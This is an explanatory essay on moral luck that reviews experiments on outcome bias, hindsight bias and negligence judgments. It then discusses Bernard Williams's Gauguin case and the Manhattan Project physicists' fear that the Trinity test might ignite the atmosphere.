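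Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* used a case much like Nagel's, in which a parent leaves a baby in the bath. Anna has filled the bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes that he will, and leaves him for five minutes. When she comes back, she finds him dead, face down in the water. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

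In Study 1a, each participant read about only one of the mothers. In Study 1b, other participants read about both, always starting with Anna. Everyone used seven-point scales to rate how wrong and how impermissible it was to leave the boy alone, how blameworthy the mother was for doing it, and how much punishment she deserved.

The table compares the ratings of Anna and Beth using Cohen's d, an effect size calculated by dividing the difference between their average ratings by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

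| Judgment | Effect when people read one story (196 people) | Effect when people read both (95 people) | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The puzzle of moral luck depends on comparing two people who we know took the same risk. Participants who read only about Anna didn't make that comparison, and had to judge how dangerous it was to leave the boy while knowing that he drowned. Those who read both stories could see that the mothers had behaved identically, and most gave them the same ratings. The small average differences in wrongness and blame came from about one person in eight.

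More than a third of these people gave the mothers different punishments, so they weren't simply copying their first answer to look consistent. In another study, Kneer and Machery asked 89 people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, and 87% agreed. Only 52% agreed that the two deserved the same punishment. The results were similar for a toymaker who doesn't test paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is harmless. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% rated the toymakers equally blameworthy, but only 55% gave them the same punishment.

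In one study, 566 people each read one story, so those who judged Beth hadn't read about Anna. On average, people rated the wrongness of Anna's action 6.00 out of 7 and Beth's 5.17. Few people seem to have thought that Beth did nothing wrong because her son was unharmed.

### How a death raises blame

The same 566 people also answered questions about the risk. The two groups gave similar answers about what the mother had known and believed. But those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read about Beth. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother *should* have believed an accident was likely, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence.

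Kneer and Machery therefore suggest that the outcome affects blame in steps. A death makes people think the danger was greater, so they think the mother was more negligent for ignoring it and therefore blame her more. They attribute the first step to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once we know it happened. Both estimates seem far too high for five minutes beside a bath, so even the people who read about Beth weren't underestimating the danger.

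To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether the outcome still predicted people's judgments after controlling for perceived probability and negligence. In the toymaker case, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on wrongness or blame, but it still had a significant effect on punishment. In the bath case, it may also have had some direct effect on wrongness.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined the same steps in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In their main case, Ms Russel grows strawberries and houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection since then, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low and the workers are pleased with their kitchens. In the other, an unforeseen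 downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

Among 169 people who each read one version, the flood had a medium to large effect on perceived probability (0.66), negligence (0.61) and blame (0.70), and a very large effect on punishment (1.18). Perceived probability and negligence accounted for the effect on blame, but only about a third of the effect on punishment.

This doesn't yet prove that anyone made a mistake, because people may think that what happened should count when we estimate how likely it was. So Kneer and Skoczeń showed both versions to another 84 people, who could see that only the weather differed. About 80% gave the two farmers the same probability of a flood, to within five percentage points. Most also rated them as equally blameworthy, though an effect of 0.49 on blame remained, larger than in the bath case. Only 49% gave them the same punishment.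 Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the effect on probability is an error by people's own standards, and more tentatively that the effect on blame is too. They think people do believe that punishment should depend partly on the outcome, although the size of the effect when participants read only one story may be partly a mistake.

### Three ways to correct for hindsight

Juries usually hear about one person and one disaster, as in the single-story experiments. Under negligence law, they are supposed to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time, but they already know how things turned out. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to reduce the influence of knowing the outcome. They asked some people to estimate the risk before learning the outcome. They showed others both possible outcomes before saying which had occurred. A third group read that Ms Russel's case had gone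 to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

| What people read or did | Effect of the flood on perceived probability | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending only | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk first | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Considered both endings | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read the expert's estimate | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

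Asking for an estimate first helped least, and it would be hard to do in court, where jurors usually know from the start that somebody was hurt. Kneer and Skoczeń think the expert's estimate worked best, because it removed the significant differences in perceived probability and negligence. But considering both endings reduced the effect on punishment more. In their second case, in which a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a junction on a normally deserted road, considering both endings also removed the significant effect on blame, while the expert's estimate left an effect of 0.40.

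An expert's estimate is probably still the most practical remedy for a court, as long as the expert is right. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that because such evidence is so influential, courts should choose experts carefully and prefer estimates that reflect scientific consensus.

Their explanation doesn't easily account for the blame that remained after the expert's evidence. More than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above 5%, but the average estimate hardly differed between those who read about the deaths and those who didn't. If both groups thought the risk was the same, hindsight bias about the risk can't explain why the first group blamed Ms Russel more. Some people seem to give the outcome itself a little weight, at least when they judge one case on its own.

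### Judging a decision when the odds are known

Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome is no evidence of how good the decision was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates each rated 15 medical decisions, which differed in who made the decision and whether it succeeded.

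In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this experiment with 692 people. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation either succeeds or fails.

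Going ahead looks sensible. If the man would live to 70 after surviving the operation and would die at 55 otherwise, his life expectancy is 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8 years with the operation, compared with 65 without it. He would also probably be free of pain.

Each participant read one version and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. People judged the decision more harshly after a failure, especially when the physician had made it, but on average they still rated it more right than wrong.

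| Who decided | Effect in the 1988 experiment (20 people) | Effect in the 2023 replication (692 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| The physician | 0.53 | 1.10 |

The effects were much larger in the 2023 replication than in Baron and Hershey's original study, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Baron and Hershey's students rated the same decisions with both outcomes, and some said they had repeated a rating because they remembered it. The replication also used a single scenario, which may have been especially effective at producing the effect.

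Participants had to correctly answer a question about the 8% risk before they could continue, so ignorance of the odds can't explain the result. Some may still have suspected, after the operation failed, that this patient had been a worse candidate than most, but that would be a strange inference, since we should expect some operations to fail if the 8% figure is right.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether people *should* take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision. Only 44 participants said no, and even they rated the decision higher when it succeeded, with an effect of 0.64. The average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". This seems to contradict the finding that most people, on reflection, give lucky and unlucky agents the same blame. But some participants may have thought the question was whether someone choosing an operation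 should consider its possible outcomes, which anyone should. Kneer and Machery put the question more clearly. They described two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind and get different results purely by chance, and 83% of participants agreed that the two were equally blameworthy.

Neither the original nor the replication included a group who rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success made the decision look better than it was, failure made it look worse, or both. Going ahead with the operation was also sensible, so people who criticised it after it failed might not excuse a reckless decision that succeeded.

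### How careless the person seems

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (2023), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin think psychologists have paid too much attention to outcomes and too little to negligence. Many experiments don't describe how careful the person was, and participants tend to assume that someone who causes a serious accident was careless. So when participants seem to be judging the outcome, they may be judging carelessness instead.

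They tested this with a story from earlier experiments about Peter Garmess, who comes home early and hears noises upstairs, though he knows that his wife and daughter are away. He takes a gun or, in another version, a baseball bat, opens the door of his daughter's bedroom, sees a shadow move and kills the person inside. The victim is either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met and who has come to collect some of her things.

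In the first experiment, with 300 mostly British participants, killing the boyfriend raised the average punishment by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Differences in participants' judgments of Garmess's negligence accounted for about 1.7 of those points. The second experiment, with 241 people, made the contrasts sharper by having the burglar escape unharmed. It also added a version in which Garmess was unarmed and only called out, which startled the intruder, who fell down the stairs. The fall killed the intruder if he was the boyfriend.

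When Garmess was unarmed, the boyfriend's death made no significant difference to how much wrongness, blame or punishment people assigned him. When he had a weapon, the death made a large difference to punishment. Most people punished him severely only if he had been negligent and an innocent person had died. Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They should have known better*, had already found the same pattern for a driver who causes an accident. Nobes and colleagues report that the driver in that study drove through a pile of leaves. If the pile contained only sticks, 3% of participants would have sent her to jail, while 80% would have jailed her for several months or more if it contained two children.

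This pattern resembles Michael Otsuka's view that bad luck can make people more blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether, though these participants applied the rule mainly to punishment.

Nobes and colleagues agree with Kneer and his co-authors that bad outcomes increase blame mostly by making people seem more negligent, but the two groups disagree about whether this is a bias. When Garmess hears the noises, most readers probably assume, as he does, that a burglar is upstairs. Readers who learn that it was a burglar may never consider any other possibility. Those who learn that it was the boyfriend realise that Garmess could have shouted a warning or found out who was there. Nobes and colleagues think it is rational for these readers to revise their opinion of him, because they have learned something relevant.

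If this is right, the people who misjudge Garmess are those who read the lucky ending, because they overlook a danger he should have thought of. The explanation works less well for Anna and Beth, because people already know why a toddler shouldn't be alone beside a full bath. An outcome can sometimes be good evidence of how large a risk was, but someone isn't careless for lacking evidence that only came later. As Kneer and Machery point out, negligence depends on the risk as it appeared at the time.

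Mark Alicke and others have proposed instead that people first condemn whoever caused the harm and then call that person negligent to justify the condemnation. Statistical checks on people's ratings can't easily rule this out, because they don't show which judgment came first. The experiments with Garmess provide better evidence, because the researchers varied his weapon as well as the outcome. When the outcome was the same, people judged him more harshly if he had behaved more dangerously. So negligence affects blame, although Nobes and colleagues accept that blame may also affect how negligent someone seems.

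### Experts and near misses

People with relevant training are less prone to outcome bias, but they still show it. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people (100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 patient safety experts) descriptions of three hospital incidents, including a fall and a wrong dose, and the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died.

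On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 on average when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. The difference was small, but the outcome also affected their recommendations. Six of the 41 experts chose at least one punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, compared with ten when the patient died. Participants thought the incidents were highly avoidable whatever the outcome, so the higher responsibility ratings apparently didn't come from thinking that fatal incidents were easier to prevent.

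They also thought it was more important to investigate a death (4.73 out of 5) than an incident that did little or no harm (4.09). This is understandable, since a bereaved family is owed an explanation. But the mistake behind a less harmful incident may kill a later patient, so a hospital that investigates only deaths will miss many chances to prevent them.

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers count a near miss as a success, so they feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the risk one would calculate from the statistics. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one group about near misses,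 to see how that information affected people.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions. The effect isn't universal. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 shortly before Hurricane Fran. The researchers looked for but didn't find a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the second warning because the first came to nothing. Dillon says much depends on the kind of near miss.

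Beth risks treating her son's safety as proof that he can be trusted beside the bath, though one uneventful bath gives her little reason to feel safer the next time the phone rings. Other people can compare her with Anna and see that she was just as careless, but Beth has seen only a boy who did as he was told.

### Whether the puzzle of moral luck survives

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise. They argue that if very few people blame the unlucky person more when they compare a lucky and an unlucky case, there is nothing to reconcile with the control principle. They compare the effect of reading only one story to misreading "The old man the boat". Most readers stumble over this sentence at first but can see on reflection that it is grammatical, with "man" as the verb.

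One published reply accepts these results but argues that the puzzle remains. It relies on Machery's own suggestion that implicit biases are traits, shown in behavior, rather than mental states. A manager may sincerely reject sexism and still promote men over equally good women. Likewise, people may sincerely tell a researcher that luck doesn't affect blame and still treat unlucky people more harshly in daily life. According to this reply, Nagel's puzzle was about moral practice, and he would have expected people to endorse the control principle when asked.

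The reply seems right about Nagel, and the single-story experiments confirm that everyday judgments conflict with the control principle. But such a conflict isn't always a philosophical puzzle. If people blame Anna more only because they overestimate the danger, they are applying the control principle to a false belief, and correcting the belief would remove the conflict. The expert-witness experiment is the best test of this, because it made people's estimates of the risk nearly equal. About half of the outcome's effect on blame remained. The puzzle therefore seems to remain in practice, though in a weaker form than philosophers have assumed.

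No survey can settle whether Ursula deserves more blame than Lara, because the majority could be wrong. The participants in the bath and flood experiments were also all recruited in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge differently. But the results do weaken Moore's argument from our reactions, because those reactions are less convincing as evidence if they depend partly on mistakes about probability and most people give them up when they compare two cases. Nobes and colleagues also suggest that "How blameworthy is she for her action?" and "How much blame does she deserve?" may get different answers because people take the second to be about the harm as well. Frick's distinction between being at fault and being a fitting object of resentment would predict something similar.

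The wrongness ratings also offer evidence about what people ordinarily mean by "wrong". If people meant "wrong given how things actually turned out", they should have rated Anna's act as much more wrong than Beth's, but 89% of those who read both stories rated the two acts as equally wrong. This fits the evidence-relative sense better, at least when the question is about leaving a child alone and not about causing his death. Objectivists could reply that people were rating how reckless the mothers were, since the experiments didn't ask them to separate recklessness from wrongness.

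Punishment is harder for Kneer and Machery to explain away, because many people still punish the unlucky person more even when they see both cases. Kneer and Machery answer that punishment has other purposes, such as deterrence, so it needn't match blame. But Lewis's objection about attempted murder also applies here, since a penalty for driving drunk could deter Lara and Ursula equally well. People who want Ursula to serve a longer sentence therefore need some other reason, and the experiments don't show what it is.

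## Gauguin's desertion of his family and justification by success

Unlike the two drunk drivers, some people take a risk to achieve something valuable. If they succeed, they can claim that their success justified the risk. Philosophers usually discuss this claim through an example in Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", which The Information Philosopher reproduces.

Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* recounts that the painter Paul Gauguin left his wife and five children in 1885 and later moved to the South Seas. Williams's Gauguin, a simplified and partly fictional version of him, cares about his family and knows they will suffer badly without him, but leaves because he thinks life in Tahiti will make him a real painter. Williams sets aside a Gauguin who doesn't care about his family, because such a man would be taking no moral risk.

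A reckless rescuer or a man with a revolver may harm nobody, but Gauguin's family lose a husband and father whatever happens. He risks achieving nothing that could be weighed against their loss.

### Why only success could justify him

Gauguin can't know beforehand whether he will succeed, so Williams asks whether a moral rule could have permitted him to leave his family anyway. A rule that great artists may neglect their families is no use to Gauguin, who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are *convinced* that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams thinks requiring a reasonable conviction is no better, because he can't see what would make it reasonable, and he asks whether Gauguin should "consult professors of art".

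This last step seems too quick. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, mentions good early results and praise from teachers and experts as signs of promise. Such signs can't guarantee great paintings, but they can indicate how likely they are, and the evidence for most decisions does no more than that.

Williams concludes that "the only thing that will justify [Gauguin's] choice will be success itself". More exactly, Gauguin will have a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, and none if he fails. But the choice may never be justified, since the lack of a justification beforehand doesn't imply that there will be one later. Williams therefore has to explain how success could justify it, which he does by describing how Gauguin will look back on his decision.

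He accepts that for most decisions, how well we thought matters more than how things turned out. Someone who weighs the odds sensibly and is unlucky may be sorry about the result, but she finds nothing to change in how she decides. This attitude makes sense because she will face many similar choices and identifies more with her way of choosing than with any single result.

Gauguin makes this choice only once. If he succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, and he will judge his decision as the painter he has become. He may be sorry for what he did to his family, but he can't wish overall that he had stayed. If he fails, the project he left them for will have proved worthless, and his deepest regret will be that he left. Williams says that success can, in this sense, justify the decision for Gauguin himself.

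Williams doesn't think success justifies every big gamble that pays off. The outcome has to shape the person's sense of what matters in his life. He also says that a trustee isn't entitled to gamble with children's money, even if the children will get all the profits, and that winning "will not remove, or start to remove, that objection". The rescuer who guesses the right mine shaft seems closer to the trustee than to Gauguin, since she also gambles with something that belongs to other people.

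### Two ways to fail

Failure doesn't always show that Gauguin was wrong to leave. Suppose an injury on the voyage prevents him from ever painting again. His family will have suffered for nothing, so he has no justification. But he never finds out whether he could have become a great painter, so the failure doesn't show that his choice was unjustified either. Williams calls this an extrinsic failure, because its cause has nothing to do with the project. If Gauguin reaches Tahiti, works for years and proves to have no gift, the failure is intrinsic, and he learns that he left because of a mistaken belief in his talent.

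Other people can be part of the cause of an intrinsic failure. Williams's second example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for Vronsky. Their relationship has to make up for everything she has given up, and it fails under the strain. The failure would also have been intrinsic if Vronsky had killed himself, but not if he had died in an accident.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* adds a case that Williams doesn't discuss, in which Gauguin's work is mediocre but an eccentric critic makes it succeed. The article suggests that this kind of luck would leave Gauguin neither justified nor unjustified.

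| What happens | Verdict on the choice |
|---|---|
| Gauguin's talent produces great paintings | Justified, from his own later standpoint |
| Gauguin works for years and proves to have no gift | Unjustified |
| An injury on the voyage stops him painting | Neither |
| A critic makes his mediocre work succeed | Probably neither |
| Anna's life with Vronsky collapses under its own strain | Unjustified |
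| Vronsky dies in an accident | Neither |

On one reading of these verdicts, the outcome matters as evidence. Whether Gauguin had the gift may already have been settled when he boarded the ship, just as the bullet's position was settled when the man pulled the trigger. Years of bad paintings would show that he never had the gift, while an injury wouldn't show whether he had it. But if so, success only shows that he was right about himself and doesn't make him right. Williams allows that some people who make such decisions may even have known that they would succeed, but he replies that this wouldn't have helped them decide, because at the time they couldn't tell such knowledge from mere confidence.

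The difference between the two kinds of failure matters to Gauguin but means little to his wife and children, who are just as badly off whether he loses the use of his hand or never had any talent.

### What the family can still say

Williams mostly writes about rational justification, meaning whether Gauguin can stand by his decision when he looks back on it. He says even a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to the people he hurt, and has no right to demand that they accept his reasons. He compares them to people a politician has cheated or injured to get a good result. The rest of us may approve of what the politician did, but the victims' complaints are still justified, and it would be patronising to tell them they are too involved to see the whole picture.

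Thomas Nagel, whose essay on moral luck began as a reply to Williams, took this as a sign that Gauguin's justification isn't a moral one. Williams answered that an act can be morally justified even if somebody has a legitimate complaint about it, but added that perhaps we should accept Nagel's conclusion anyway.

Bernard Williams has an argument either way against his main target, the idea that moral value is both immune to luck and more important than any other value, which he found in its purest form in Immanuel Kant. If Gauguin's justification is moral, then morality depends partly on luck. If it isn't, and we are still glad that he went, then something else seems to matter more to us than morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that our gladness may be misguided, and that moral value could be very important without being supreme. Neither option gives Gauguin a way to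 justify himself to his family.

### What success is supposed to change

It is hard to explain why success justifies Gauguin, even if only to himself. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, examines six readings of Williams's essay and finds problems with all of them.

The simplest reading is that great paintings are valuable enough to make up for what Gauguin did. But if only the paintings counted, it wouldn't matter whether an injury or a lack of talent had prevented them. This reading also doesn't fit Anna Karenina's case, because a happy life with Vronsky wouldn't have given the world anything like Gauguin's pictures.

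Perhaps self-realisation, living the life that is truly their own, justifies both Gauguin and Anna Karenina. If so, success matters less than Williams thought. Lang imagines a second Gauguin who only wants to spend his days painting and doesn't mind if the results are bad. He could realise himself without producing anything good, so he wouldn't have to wait to find out whether he was right to leave.

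Williams's remarks about regret suggest that Gauguin is justified because, once he has succeeded, he doesn't regret leaving. Lang points out that Gauguin can't be sure in advance that success will take away his regret. If he is sure, he has probably already stopped caring about his family. And if he turns out to have no regrets, his lack of regret may reflect his character more than the morality of what he did, since plenty of people fail to regret things they shouldn't have done.

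In Lang's most refined version, success changes the standpoint from which Gauguin judges. Before he leaves, he sees deserting his family as a serious wrong that nothing has yet made up for. After he succeeds, he sees it as part of a life he endorses, though he can still imagine his earlier view and feel its pull. This fits most of what Williams says. But Lang describes a third Gauguin, who paints for years with little success and is disappointed, then comes to believe that the attempt was worthwhile anyway. His standpoint has changed and his deepest regret has gone, but he hasn't achieved what was supposed to justify him. People's standpoints can also change for the worse, and Williams doesn't explain which changes can justify someone. A defender of morality can therefore say that its demands still apply to the successful Gauguin, even though he no longer feels them as he once did.

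Dan-Cohen (2008), in *Luck and Identity*, tries to explain why a successful Gauguin can't regret his decision. He thinks that some projects come to define who a person is. If Gauguin had stayed in France and worked in a bank, the bank clerk wouldn't have been the same person as the painter. The painter can't coherently wish that he had stayed, because he would be wishing to be somebody else. A failed Gauguin can regret leaving, because painting never came to define him.

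People do seem to have regrets that this demanding view of identity rules out. In his 2014 review of R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, Nagel describes a man who fails to marry the woman he loves. He marries someone else and builds his life around his new family, but he may always wish he had married the first woman. It seems wrong to tell him that he is really wishing to be another person.

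Even if Gauguin couldn't regret leaving his family, Dan-Cohen doesn't think that would justify him. He imagines a lifelong swindler who realises in old age how nasty and wasteful his life has been. The swindler can't coherently wish for a different life either, but nobody would say this justifies the swindling.

### The reasons he had when he left

The main objection to Williams is that a decision's justification depends on what the person had reason to believe at the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would need to know what Gauguin had reason to think would happen to his family, what signs he had of great talent, and whether he had good reason to think that his family was holding him back and that the South Seas would help. Nothing that happened in Tahiti could change the answers. People often defend their decisions by pointing to good results, but those results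 don't show that a decision was justified when it was made.

Rosell imagines a Gauguin who becomes just as great a painter, but who had no reasonable sign of talent when he left his family, only a passion for painting. It would be very odd to say he had been justified in believing he could become great. Similarly, Rosell thinks that in one important respect the decision to invade Iraq was either justified or not on the day leaders made it. This would be true even if Iraq became a democracy and the attacks stopped, although many people would then say the invasion had been justified, and many Iraqis might be grateful for it.

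On this view, success is at most evidence that a decision was justified when it was made. Suppose that 100 people leave their families to paint with good evidence of talent and 20 of them become great painters, while another 100 leave with no such evidence and only one succeeds. If all we know about someone is that he left and succeeded, the probability that he had good evidence is 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%. His success is therefore a strong reason to think he chose sensibly. But if we learn that he was the one who succeeded without such evidence, we should conclude that he was as reckless as the 99 who failed.

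Williams's best reply is that the usual standard doesn't apply to a choice like Gauguin's. To weigh his options beforehand, Gauguin would need a way to compare life as a painter with life at home. But what he will later want and value depends on which life he chooses, and Williams denies that there is any neutral "currency of satisfactions" for comparing the two. He therefore rejects John Rawls's principle that a rational person should always act so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out. Careful thought can't guarantee that someone won't blame himself later if the choice itself will shape what he values.

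This reply has some force, but only about how good the new life would be for Gauguin, which he may have been unable to judge beforehand. He could still assess what leaving would do to his family without knowing who he would become, because poverty would be as bad for them if he became a great painter as if he failed.

Gauguin's defenders could also deny that success is what justifies him. Wallace's *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016) discusses Carla Bagnoli's reading of Williams, on which Gauguin's art gave him the stronger reason from the start. His lack of regret then results from his justification and is not its source. Wallace doubts that Williams meant this, because it leaves unclear why anyone would have to wait for success. Bagnoli's reading may provide a better defence of Gauguin than Williams's own, but it makes his justification depend on the reasons he had when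 he left.

### Being glad without being justified

Wallace thinks Williams wrongly assumed that a decision we can't regret must have been justified. In *Précis of The View from Here*, he defines "all-in regret" as a preference, on the whole, that something in the past had been different. Its opposite is affirmation, a preference that it had not been different. People can affirm something and still find it painful to remember.

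Wallace's main example, from Derek Parfit, is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child, although she is far too young to look after it properly. She shouldn't have done it. But she comes to love the child, who wouldn't exist if she had waited, so she can't wish that she had decided differently. In *Replies*, Wallace says that the same is true of Gauguin. His career as a painter depended on leaving his family, so he may be unable to regret it on balance, but this doesn't make his leaving justified.

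Affirming a past act doesn't justify it, and this is even clearer when the good result has nothing to do with what the person was trying to do. Nagel illustrates Wallace's view with a friend who promises to drive you to the airport but doesn't turn up. You miss your flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. You can't regret that your friend broke the promise, even though he shouldn't have.

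Wallace also argues that affirming something commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it. If two of your partner's ancestors met in a refugee camp, being wholeheartedly glad that your partner exists may commit you to affirming the war that drove them there. Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests a limit on how far back the commitment extends. Even if Wallace is right, nobody would conclude that the people who started the war were justified. This seems to be a strong reason to distinguish affirming something from judging it justified.

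The young mother can be glad without much reservation, because the main moral objection to her decision was on behalf of her child, and the child is glad to be alive. Gauguin's wife and children have no such reason to be glad that he left, and their claims against him didn't disappear when he became a great painter. According to Nagel, Wallace therefore thinks that Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent. Gauguin can be glad that he became a painter while wishing he could have done it without deserting anyone.

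The same distinction applies to people who enjoy his pictures. Williams says they have reason to be glad that Gauguin succeeded, and therefore that he tried. They can accept this and still think he should have stayed at home.

### Testing a claim of vindication

When someone says that success has vindicated a risky decision, it helps to ask to whom and by what value the decision is supposed to be justified, and whether the success came from the project itself or from chance.

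The people who gain from a success are often not the people who were harmed or endangered by the attempt. Gauguin may be able to justify his choice to himself, but his family can reject the justification even if every museum in the world accepts it. If we name the value that was achieved, we can ask whether it was worth the harm and whether the person was pursuing it. The friend whose broken promise saved your life, for example, wasn't trying to save it. We can also ask about the role of chance, to see whether the person was relying on something real. Gauguin left because he rightly thought he could paint, whereas the trustee relied on luck and happened to get it.

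| Success | Who might accept it as a justification? | What value did it achieve? | Did it come from the project or from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauguin's talent produces great paintings | Gauguin and perhaps his admirers, but not necessarily his family | Art and a meaningful life | The project |
| A critic makes his mediocre work famous | Perhaps Gauguin | Fame | Chance |
| A trustee wins with the children's money | Nobody, though the children may be glad | More money for the children | Chance |
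| A broken promise keeps you off a doomed flight | Nobody, though you are glad | Your life | Chance |
| The unreinforced bridge holds | Perhaps those who saved the money, but not the driver | The cost of reinforcing it | Chance, as far as anyone knew |

Good answers to all of these questions wouldn't make up for a lack of good reasons at the time. A man who left his family on a whim and turned out to be a genius could point to great paintings that came from his own talent, but he would still have had no good reason to leave when he did.

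## The Trinity test of 1945 and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, some physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world. They could at least try to calculate the chance of this, whereas Gauguin had no way to calculate his chances of becoming a great painter. On 16 July 1945, they exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. The atmosphere didn't catch fire, and physicists now know that it couldn't have.

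### What the physicists feared

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the laboratory at Los Alamos, brought a few theorists together in Berkeley. They hoped that the heat of an atomic bomb would start nuclear fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether it might also start fusion in the nitrogen in the air. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, one of the theorists, described what happened.

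Atomic nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot gas. If two nitrogen nuclei did fuse, they would release energy and heat the air around them, and more nuclei might then fuse. But hot air also loses energy as X-rays, which pass straight through the cooler air outside. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

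Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Robert Serber, who was also there, wrote in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that ignition was "a question only for a few hours". But Oppenheimer had already told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates their meeting, beside a lake in Michigan, to July 1943. Bethe and *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) put it in 1942, which fits the timing of the Berkeley discussions better.

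Compton went on worrying. Bethe said Compton never saw his calculations or the better ones that followed. According to Serber, the idea got into a document sent to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and asked about it again. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton even treated the danger as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

### What they had calculated by July 1945

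The best-known document on the subject is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, but it is dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the test. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Trinity with the release of AI models and is written as though the physicists had the report before the explosion. The three men probably reused earlier work, but we can't tell from their report exactly what anyone knew on the morning of the test.

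The earlier evidence began with Bethe's calculation in 1942. Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos, and he and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller credited Konopinski with proving that a fusion reaction could not spread.

David Hawkins described the early calculations in a 1947 official history of the laboratory. The theorists chose the reaction that would be easiest to start, and assumed that it released as much energy as possible and that nuclei fused as readily as theory allowed. Even at about 35 billion degrees, more than a hundred times hotter than they expected an atomic bomb to be, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

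Before the test, physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that they therefore couldn't call ignition impossible. Bethe (1946) trusted the theory more. Writing eight months after Trinity, but relying mostly on older physics, he estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to around a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 times hotter, and even there the most important reactions take millions of years. He admitted that physicists should be cautious about energies above those studied in the laboratory. But the nuclei around a bomb would not reach such energies, and for slow nuclei the theory had always agreed with experiment.

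Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion in 1946 without assuming that the air would stay so cool. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any under consideration could produce those temperatures, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction.

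The report ends less confidently. The three physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they couldn't rule out that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called further work "highly desirable" because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Bethe also wanted physicists to repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

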